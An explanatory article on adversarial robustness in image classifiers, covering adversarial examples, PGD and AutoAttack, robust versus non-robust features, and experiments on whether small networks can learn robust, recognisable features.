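# How model capacity affects the learning of robust, semantically structured features

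## What are model capacity, robust features and semantically structured features?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small changes to its input that are designed to mislead it. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". Ordinary training produces classifiers that are accurate on unaltered images but easily misled by such changes. Another kind of training makes them more robust but takes more computation. The resulting networks often respond to shapes and object parts that people recognise, but this training seems to work better on large networks than on small ones. Whether a small network can have the same benefits depends partly on how one defines a network's size, a robust feature and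 a feature that people recognise.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the new one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

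The damage came from the choice of direction. Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel that way. To explain why the effect is so large, they consider a unit in the network that computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average magnitude *m*. If every input moves by ε in the worst direction, the sum moves by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε at 8/255, the sum can move by about 96*m*, as much as if 96 of those numbers had gone from zero to their maximum. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the changes it makes to the sum mostly cancel.

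Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal definition. Let a classifier assign the score $g_k(x)$ to each class *k*, and let it correctly place the image *x* in class *c*. Then *z* is an adversarial example for *x* if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z)\le \varepsilon .$$

In words, the highest score goes to a wrong class, and *z* lies within distance ε, the perturbation budget, of the original. Two common distances are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any one pixel value, and $\ell_2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change. A budget is hard to interpret without knowing the distance and the dataset. Under $\ell_\infty$, the usual values are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible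 under much larger changes.

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it labels correctly however an attacker changes them within the budget. Tests usually measure the share that it labels correctly under a particular attack, so a reported robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

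### Adversarial training, PGD and AutoAttack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of robust training as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (*x*, *y*) is an image and its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs are drawn from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The change to the image is δ, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the budget, and *L* is the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss low under that attack.

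Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The image after *t* steps is $x^t$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises, and sgn keeps only its sign, so each pixel value moves by the step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back within it. The panda attack is one such step with α = ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point near the image and took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training images and uses the altered images to update the parameters.

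PGD could find a mildly harmful change to an image and miss a far worse one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Rare, much worse points may still exist, but the result suggests that gradient-based attacks will seldom find them. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

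PGD can fail as a test of robustness without any visible sign. Croce and Hein attribute these failures to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but raises its confidence so close to 100% that the computed gradient of this loss rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so a fragile network appears robust.

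Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings for every model. The first is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. The second uses the same method with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled, and it targets nine wrong classes in turn. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and lower by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while another defence fell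 from 66.9% to 26.93%.

AutoAttack became the test behind RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defence models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack is still in use, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). A three-point gap between a small and a large network is uninformative if one was tested with PGD and the other with AutoAttack.

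### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that accurate classifiers are easy to fool in large part because of the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can reverse, and ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern.

Their definitions cover a task with two labels, *y* = +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* from the image to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label, meaning that the product of the two is at least ρ on average:

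$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here, inf is the lowest value that an attacker can force, and Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed changes. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. In applied work, the functions are often parts of a network. For example, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) treats each unit in the layer just before the final classification as one feature.

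A toy problem from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, illustrates the definitions. The label is +1 or −1, and one input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A further *d* inputs are almost pure noise, each with a mean of η times the label. If *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each noisy input alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of each noisy input from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label, which makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack barely changes the first input, so a classifier that uses only that input is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this problem any classifier with at least 99% clean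 accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, regardless of the amount of training data.

Ilyas and colleagues then tried to separate the two sorts of feature in real images. In their first experiment they took an adversarially trained network (a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design) and built a new training set from CIFAR-10. For each training image they started from another, randomly chosen image and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity in the network's penultimate layer as the target. The altered image received the target's label. Features that the robust network used should then still predict the label, while others should not, since the starting image had nothing to do with it. On this "robustified" set they trained a fresh network in the ordinary way. As a control they repeated the construction with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. All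 four networks below faced the original test images, with $\ell_2$ budgets:

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

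Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget. This was still well below the accuracy from adversarial training, and the gap was wider at the larger budget.

The second experiment isolates the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class for each image, applied a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the pictures simply look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still reached 63.3% accuracy on the untouched CIFAR-10 test set when the wrong classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, they gave each image the label of the class after its own in the list, so that the visible content of each class was consistently paired with the same wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The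 perturbations must have carried patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the assigned class, and the new network learned them.

Both results replicate, but the robustness gained by training on robustified images nearly disappears at a larger perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) obtained 62.0% and 33.4% in the relabelling experiment. Their network trained on robustified images had 84.5% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 42.2% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. They attribute this drop to non-robust features, which ordinary training can extract even from robustified images.

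They also found adversarial examples that use no feature of the data at all. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. If a perturbation fools the attacked network but barely changes the copies' output, it exploits a quirk of that network, and they call the perturbation an adversarial bug. By one of their thresholds, such bugs made up about a third of the successful attacks on an ordinary network at 3/255, and 0.1% at 8/255.

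Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern that helps in supervised classification may be a shortcut peculiar to that way of training. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by four methods, three of which learn from images without labels, and compared the results with training on the original images. In the worst of the four, the robust version preserved 79% of the original accuracy and the non-robust version 31%. Networks trained on the robust version also showed little robustness under AutoAttack. The relabelling result still holds, since non-robust patterns do predict labels for a supervised classifier. But these findings contradict the idea that one can filter a dataset once and get robust networks from it by any method. Robustness depends on what a network computes from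 the image, which makes the network's capacity relevant.

### Three meanings of capacity

Model capacity is, loosely, the range of functions a network can represent. The most common measure is the parameter count, which is easy to compare across papers but doesn't reflect how the parameters are arranged.

A network's width is the number of units in each layer, or of filters in an image network, and its depth is the number of layers in sequence. Each weight connects a unit in one layer to a unit in the next, so doubling every layer's width roughly quadruples the number of weights, whereas doubling the depth roughly doubles it. Mądry and colleagues varied capacity through width, making most layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, which gave those layers about a hundred times as many weights. Deep networks can also represent some functions with fewer parameters than shallow ones, as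 *Representational Capacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes. None of these counts determines how many features a network holds, because features can share neurons. This sharing is called superposition, and adversarial training reduces it, according to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026).

The third meaning of capacity concerns the functions that training reaches. *Building effective deep neural network architectures one feature at a time* (2017) distinguishes representational capacity, which depends on the choice and size of the model, from effective capacity, which also depends on the optimisation method and regularisation (measures against overfitting). The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) makes a related distinction between what an architecture could express and the complexity of the function that a trained network computes.

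For robustness, the functions a network can represent can differ considerably from those that training finds. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any function, including a robust one, if the layer is wide enough, but that this doesn't guarantee a training algorithm will find such a function. So when a small network fails at adversarial training, its architecture may be unable to represent a function that is both accurate and robust, or training from random starting weights may fail to reach one. The parameter count is not enough to determine which explanation is correct. If another training method makes the same small architecture robust, then the original failure was due to training.

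### Semantically structured features

A semantically structured feature responds to something a person can recognise and name, such as an ear or a wheel. The definition involves human judgement, so researchers need indirect measures.

The simplest method uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which PGD also uses. Tsipras and colleagues displayed this gradient as an image, in which strong values mark the pixels that most affect the prediction, and looked for edges and outlines of the object rather than speckle. The method takes little compute and needs no extra training, but the person who made the image usually judges the result by eye, which is a weakness.

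Feature inversion tests the network's internal representation. Let *R*(*x*) be the activity of the penultimate layer for the image *x*. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, start from one image, $x_1$, and search for the change that makes its representation match that of a second image, $x_2$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

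If the representation encodes recognisable content, the altered image should look like $x_2$. If it still looks like $x_1$, two pictures that a person finds entirely different have nearly the same representation. Researchers can measure this by limiting the length of δ and recording how closely the two representations match. In a related test, feature visualisation, they change an image to maximise a single component of *R* and check whether the result shows anything a person can name.

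Human raters can make the judgement directly. They look at the images that most strongly activate a unit, or at a visualisation of the unit, and say what the images have in common or pick another image that belongs with them. The score measures how much the raters agree. This method is slower and more expensive, and the score depends on the task and on which units the experimenters choose to show.

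The definition of a robust feature involves only labels and allowed changes, and none of these measures. A feature can therefore be robust or semantically structured without being both. A feature that detects the fine grain of fur is easy to name, but a change of 8/255 per pixel might well overwrite the grain. A weighted sum of bright and dark areas scattered across the picture might predict the label and withstand an attack of that size without corresponding to anything a person would point to.

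Robust features and semantically structured features still often coincide. In medical scans, for instance, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes the robust features as the more anatomically meaningful ones. Tsipras and colleagues explain that researchers choose allowed changes that people do not notice, so a network trained to ignore them shares at least that insensitivity with human vision. Engstrom and colleagues describe the set of allowed changes as a prior, an assumption built in before training about which features the network should learn. With a different set, there would be less reason to expect the network to learn features that people recognise.

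Ilyas and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a robust model's gradients should look cleaner. They consider two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread and opposite means. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class means divided by the variance, and its gradient points along those weights. Suppose the class means are at plus and minus (1, 0.1), with variances of 1 and 0.01. The gradient then points along (1, 10), almost entirely in the second direction, although the classes lie ten times further apart in the first. Robust training acts roughly like adding a constant to every variance. With 0.1 added, the gradient points along (0.91, 0.91), much closer to the line that joins the two class means. For photographs, moving along that line could mean making a cat look more like a dog. The calculation doesn't depend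 on what people can recognise, so robust training would turn the gradient towards the difference between the classes even if that difference were a pattern nobody could name.

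## Can a small network learn robust features at all?

In 2016 and 2017, two groups of researchers trained image classifiers of different sizes on adversarial examples, and both found that larger networks became more robust. One group's smallest networks, when trained this way, gave every image the same label. Later experiments suggest that the training method at least partly caused this failure.

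### Early experiments with network size

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) varied the size of Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, by multiplying the number of filters in every layer by a factor from 0.5 to 2. The largest network was four times as wide as the smallest and had about 16 times as many weights. At each size, they trained one network in the ordinary way and another on batches in which half the images were adversarial.

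Their training attack took a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They avoided the one-step attack from the panda example because it uses the true label and leaves a trace of it in the image. A network trained on that attack learned to use the trace, and scored 87.0% on attacked images but only 76.6% on clean ones.

Clean accuracy also rose with size, so Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean images. In the adversarially trained networks, this ratio rose consistently with width and was close to 1 for one-step attacks at twice the normal width. Making the network deeper by two blocks of layers also raised accuracy, from 77.6% to 78.1% on clean images and from 73.5% to 75.4% under a one-step attack with a budget of 2/255.

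These gains mostly disappeared when the attack took many steps. Against a repeated version of the training attack at a budget of 16/255, the adversarially trained Inception v3 had 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Wider networks usually did better against such attacks, with some exceptions, but none came near a ratio of 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step attacks, which didn't help, and suggested that resisting such attacks might take much larger networks.

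Mądry and colleagues made many-step training work on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they began with a network of two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a hidden layer of 64 units, and kept doubling all three numbers. Four doublings give the 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units of their main MNIST network, which reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% against their strongest PGD attack at a budget of 0.3. Going by the layer sizes, the smallest network has about 13,000 weights outside its convolutional layers and the main one about 3.2 million. For CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. On both datasets, larger networks ended with lower loss when trained against a given attack.

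When trained against PGD, the smallest networks converged to predicting one fixed class, which is right for about 10% of the digits with or without an attack. The same architectures learned to classify well when trained on clean images. Mądry and colleagues concluded that low capacity forces training to give up accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness.

### Size without adversarial training

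Mądry and colleagues also reported that "capacity alone helps", meaning that larger networks were more robust even after ordinary training. They found this only for one-step attacks, and the effect was greater for small perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar but less regular pattern in their ordinarily trained networks. Under a one-step attack at 2/255, the deeper network scored 33.5% and the standard one 30.8%. When they varied the width, however, a network of intermediate width was the most robust.

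A one-step attack assumes that the loss keeps rising in the direction of the starting gradient. If a larger network's loss curves more sharply, the step may miss a nearby image with much higher loss, making the network look more robust than it is. An attack that recomputes the gradient at each step can follow the curve, and one such attack reduced the ordinary Inception v3's accuracy to 23.3% at 2/255 and 1.8% at 8/255. At a larger budget, even one step can be enough to make a network misclassify most images. After ordinary training, the main MNIST architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached 99.2% accuracy on clean digits but only 6.4% under a one-step attack at 0.3.

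Reducing capacity without adversarial training did not help either. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, trained versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet with fewer bits for each weight and each unit's output, which restricts the functions the network can represent. With full 32-bit precision, the error was 38.8% on clean images and 97.9% under a one-step attack with a budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. With one bit per weight and output, the error was 59.6% on clean images and 96.8% under the attack.

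### Why the smallest networks collapsed

The collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw could reflect a limit on what the smallest networks can represent, or a failure of training.

An architecture can be too limited to learn a robust classifier even when one exists. Suppose that one class has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the other has a point at (2, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.6, each point becomes a square of possible inputs. The squares do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists. But the two lower squares reach up to 0.6, and the square between them reaches down to 0.4, so any boundary that separates the classes has to bend. A linear classifier can therefore be accurate on the original points, but no training method can make it robust to this attack. Lower bounds on parameter counts extend this kind of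 argument to neural networks.

A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and no change to the image can raise it. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss, so it favours this constant output over any classifier whose worst-case loss is higher.

For linear classifiers, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved that above some budget the constant classifier is optimal. With two equally common classes, a short calculation gives such a budget. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the classifier compute *w*·*x* + *b*. The worst change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε lowers the margin, *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), by ε times $\lVert w\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. The average loss under attack is therefore

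$$L(w,b)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)}\big)\Big].$$

Let μ be the average of *yx*, which equals half the difference between the two class means. The function log(1 + $e^{-z}$) is convex, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin. That average margin satisfies

$$w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\;\le\;(\lVert\mu\rVert_\infty-\varepsilon)\,\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

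If the budget ε is at least $\lVert\mu\rVert_\infty$, which is half the largest difference between the class means at any pixel, the right-hand side is never positive and the loss cannot fall below log 2. Setting all weights to zero gives a loss of exactly log 2, so the constant classifier is optimal.

An experiment with handwritten digits fits this calculation. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, adversarially trained a linear classifier to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. Training worked at a budget of 0.25 and failed at 0.5. They attributed the failure to the model lacking the capacity to fit the remaining noise. But pixel values run from 0 to 1, so half the difference between two class means is never more than 0.5. An attacker with that budget can also turn every image the same shade of grey, so no network of any size could have succeeded.

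The calculation doesn't apply to deep networks, whose loss is not convex. A constant classifier may be far from the best the network can do, but training can still get stuck at one. The usual random starting weights are small, so a new network already gives nearly the same output for every image. Liu and colleagues followed the first 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved more slowly, and the network took longer to leave this starting region.

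Adversarial training can also disable an entire layer of a narrow network. Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for every training image. Adversarial training encourages dead units because an attack cannot change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, later layers receive no information about the image, so the network's output is constant. Earlier layers receive no gradient, so they stop learning. Liu and colleagues found that this usually happens when the network is narrow and the attack budget is large. In an idealised case where each unit has an even chance of dying, independently of the others, a layer of four units would die once in 16 attempts on average, and a layer of 64 almost never would.

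Liu and colleagues' remedy was to start with a budget of zero and raise it gradually. In the linear version of this warm-up, the budget at epoch *d* of *D* is

$$\varepsilon(d)=\min\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\;\varepsilon_{\max}\,\frac{d}{D}\Big),$$

where an epoch is one pass through the training data. On MNIST they set the target to 0.4 and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ to 0.8 over 100 epochs, so the budget reached its target halfway through training. The network can learn to classify digits while the attack is weak, and then adapt as the attack grows stronger.

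Liu and colleagues tested this on the same family of MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had used. Two of the networks, with 4 and 8 filters and with 8 and 16 filters, have two and four times as many filters as the smallest network in the earlier experiment. Neither converged when trained at a constant budget of 0.4. With warm-up, both trained successfully and gave what Liu and colleagues call competitive results at the full budget. They used the learning rate that worked best for a constant budget, so the comparison did not favour warm-up. These small architectures could therefore represent a robust classifier, but training at the full budget from the start had failed to find it.

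Linear warm-up helped only slightly for networks that train successfully without it. Increasing the perturbation budget linearly at the start of training lowered the robust error of the main MNIST architecture from 15.2% to 13.9%, and that of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 57.3% to 55.7%, under a strong version of PGD from AutoAttack. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not have the same benefit, and training sometimes failed to converge at higher learning rates.

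Small networks can become robust unusually easily on MNIST. Galloway and colleagues examined the first layer of the robust MNIST network published by Mądry and colleagues. Of its 32 filters, 29 were approximately zero, and each of the other three had a single non-zero weight. The layer therefore only rescales each pixel and cuts off low values, which works because the digits are almost black and white. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, but a threshold at 0.5 still separates them. Such a feature needs very little capacity and involves no recognisable shape. A threshold would destroy much of a colour photograph, because most of its pixels have intermediate values.

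### The images that small networks fail to learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) studied the effect of network size on CIFAR-10 image by image. They used four architectures: MobileNet-V2, a compact design with about 2 million parameters; ResNet-18, with about 11 million; and the wide ResNets WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10, with about 36 million and 46 million. In the wide ResNets' names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width relative to a basic ResNet.

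Lee and Chung trained 60 copies of each architecture, with ten random starts for each of six methods. One method was standard adversarial training with PGD. Another was TRADES, which trains on clean images but adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. The other four were versions of adversarial distillation, in which a network under attack learns to match the outputs of a robust teacher. Each version used a different teacher.

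Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. To limit its influence, Lee and Chung took each copy from the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy. They then attacked all 50,000 training images with ten steps of PGD. They called an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 copies of that architecture got it wrong, and learnable if all 60 got it right. The table also shows the remaining images, which some copies got right and others wrong.

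| Architecture | Wrong in all 60 copies | Mixed results | Right in all 60 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 21,636 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 22,884 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 28,693 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 32,044 | 16,397 |

The unlearnable set shrinks from 18% of the training images for MobileNet-V2 to 3% for WRN-34-10. There are therefore at least 7,420 images that every copy of MobileNet-V2 gets wrong but at least one copy of WRN-34-10 gets right. Bad labels or unreadable pictures alone cannot explain a difference of this size between architectures. Lee and Chung found the same trend on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

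The learnable set doesn't grow with network size; it is largest for ResNet-18 and smallest for WRN-34-10. This is partly because an image counts only if all 60 copies get it right, and the training methods respond differently to size. The number of images that all ten TRADES copies got right rose at every step in size, from 24,112 to 32,727. With standard PGD training, the number fell from 25,927 for ResNet-18 to 21,277 for WRN-34-10. The larger networks could learn more of the images, but under some methods their copies differed more in which ones they learned.

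These are also training images, which a large network can partly memorise. Choosing the best epoch reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The large networks may therefore have relied on memorised accidental details for some of the images that only they got right, and those details would not help on new images.

Lee and Chung attribute the unlearnable set to limits on what the smaller architectures can represent, but their counts suggest that training also contributes. All ten PGD-trained copies of MobileNet-V2 missed 13,898 images. Of those, 4,919 were classified correctly by at least one MobileNet-V2 copy trained by another method. The training method also changes how much model size matters. From MobileNet-V2 to the larger WRN-34-10, the number of images that all ten copies missed fell by 81% with PGD training, but by only 19% with one of the distillation teachers.

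The 8,979 images in the final set for MobileNet-V2 are thus images that it failed to learn with any of six training methods. This count does not directly measure what the architecture can represent. A seventh method might teach it some of these images. Also, different copies of the network may succeed on different images, and a single small network might be unable to get all of those right at once.

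MobileNet-V2 also differs from the ResNets in layer design, which can matter as well as size. Liu and colleagues found that their ResNet-18 had a robust error of 57.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for VGG, an older design with more parameters. The ResNet-18 also had a much lower clean error, at 18.6% compared with 28.3%.

Lee and Chung used feature inversion to see what a ResNet-18 had extracted from learnable and unlearnable images. They started from random noise and adjusted it to match the network's representation of an image attacked with PGD. The result showed clear object shapes for learnable images, but noise or distorted fragments for unlearnable ones.

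When the ResNet-18 classified an image robustly, its representation contained a recognisable object, which links robustness to recognisable features within a single network. The evidence is a few example pictures that readers judge by eye. Lee and Chung did not repeat the test on the wide ResNets, so the test doesn't show whether a larger network extracts a recognisable shape from the images that the ResNet-18 fails to learn.

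Unlearnable images also harm the rest of training. Lee and Chung built training sets from learnable CIFAR-10 images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, the gap between a PGD-trained ResNet-18's robust accuracy on training and test images widened. As part of a wider theory of teachers and students, they argue that a network that cannot use an image's robust features can still lower its loss by memorising noise in that image, and an attacker can exploit what it has memorised.

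### The case for starting small

In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway and colleagues argue that unnecessary capacity makes a network less robust. They point to the robust MNIST network, which left most of its first-layer filters unused. They recommend starting with a small, strongly regularised network, checking that it has learned meaningful features, and only then adding capacity. They regularised mainly with weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so weights that contribute little to the classification shrink towards zero.

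Their simplest test case was the linear classifier for the digits 3 and 7, which they examined further in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. It has one weight for each of the 784 pixels and one other parameter. For a linear classifier, the one-step attack is the strongest possible under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so the robust accuracies below, at a budget of 0.25, are exact.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
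|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 1% |
| Weight decay, starting from the average 3 minus the average 7 | 96% | 41% |
| Adversarial | about 96% | about 71% |

Guessing would give 50%, so only the adversarially trained classifier was usefully robust at this budget. It shows that 785 parameters can be enough to tell two digits apart with this robustness. But its weights did not look like digits, whereas those of the weight-decay classifier visibly resembled a 3 and a 7. The adversarially trained classifier also fell to chance when Galloway and colleagues turned a few well-chosen pixels white, an attack that the weight-decay classifier resisted better.

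Galloway and colleagues got their strongest result for small networks on CIFAR-10, in the earlier paper. The network had three convolutional layers and about 1.5% as many parameters as the wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues. They added strong weight decay to adversarial training with 20-step PGD. The attacker knew all the network's weights, could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and took 50 PGD steps. The network reached 56% accuracy on clean images and kept 72% of that under attack, for a robust accuracy of about 40%.

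The wide ResNet kept only 52% of its clean accuracy under attack, and Galloway and colleagues count this in favour of the small network. The comparison is misleading, because a network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label keeps all of its 10% accuracy. The ratio that Kurakin and colleagues used has the same weakness. The small network was 5.6 percentage points less accurate than the wide ResNet under attack and 31.7 points less accurate on clean images. Still, it came within six points of the leading robust accuracy of the time with a small fraction of the parameters, and it did not collapse under PGD training.

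This network's features were easier to interpret in some respects. Weight decay had removed about 72% of the filters in the first layer. The remaining filters included one each for red, green and blue, and others that detected vertical, horizontal and diagonal edges. Galloway and colleagues also started from noise and gradually changed it to raise the score of a chosen class. With the small network, this produced pictures that plausibly resembled the class, and the network's confidence in them was between 29% and 54%. The wide ResNet was 100% confident in pictures that still looked like noise. Galloway and colleagues judged the resemblance themselves rather than using a panel of raters. Colours and edges are also much simpler than the object parts that a larger network might detect.

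The follow-up paper used an even smaller network, with 184,800 parameters, or 0.4% as many as the wide ResNet. Galloway and colleagues chose its width because, with twice as many filters, they could make the network reproduce some of its training images in fine detail, which they took as a sign of memorisation. They trained the smaller network on clean images for 50 epochs before starting PGD training, a delay that resembles an abrupt form of budget warm-up.

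They describe this network as seemingly more interpretable than the wide ResNet, and found it more robust to attacks that change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the wide ResNet was more robust at the standard 8/255, and the small network was more robust only above 40/255, five times that budget. That advantage has limited practical value for anyone concerned with changes people would not notice, but it suggests that some of the larger network's robustness was specific to the attack it had trained on.

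Weight decay also helps large networks, so the benefits of regularisation are not a reason to prefer small ones. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), a WRN-34-10 trained with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005 was more robust than versions trained with 0.0001 or 0.0002, at the same clean accuracy. But when Galloway and colleagues retrained the wide ResNet with ten or a hundred times its original weight decay, its clean accuracy did not exceed 30%. Their small network tolerated even stronger weight decay, perhaps partly because it had far fewer layers.

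Both papers by Galloway and colleagues appeared before AutoAttack, so 40% is an upper bound on the small network's robust accuracy. The gradient failure that Croce and Hein found in very confident networks is unlikely here, since strong weight decay keeps confidence low. If the small network lost the same three percentage points under AutoAttack as the wide ResNet, its robust accuracy would be about 37%.

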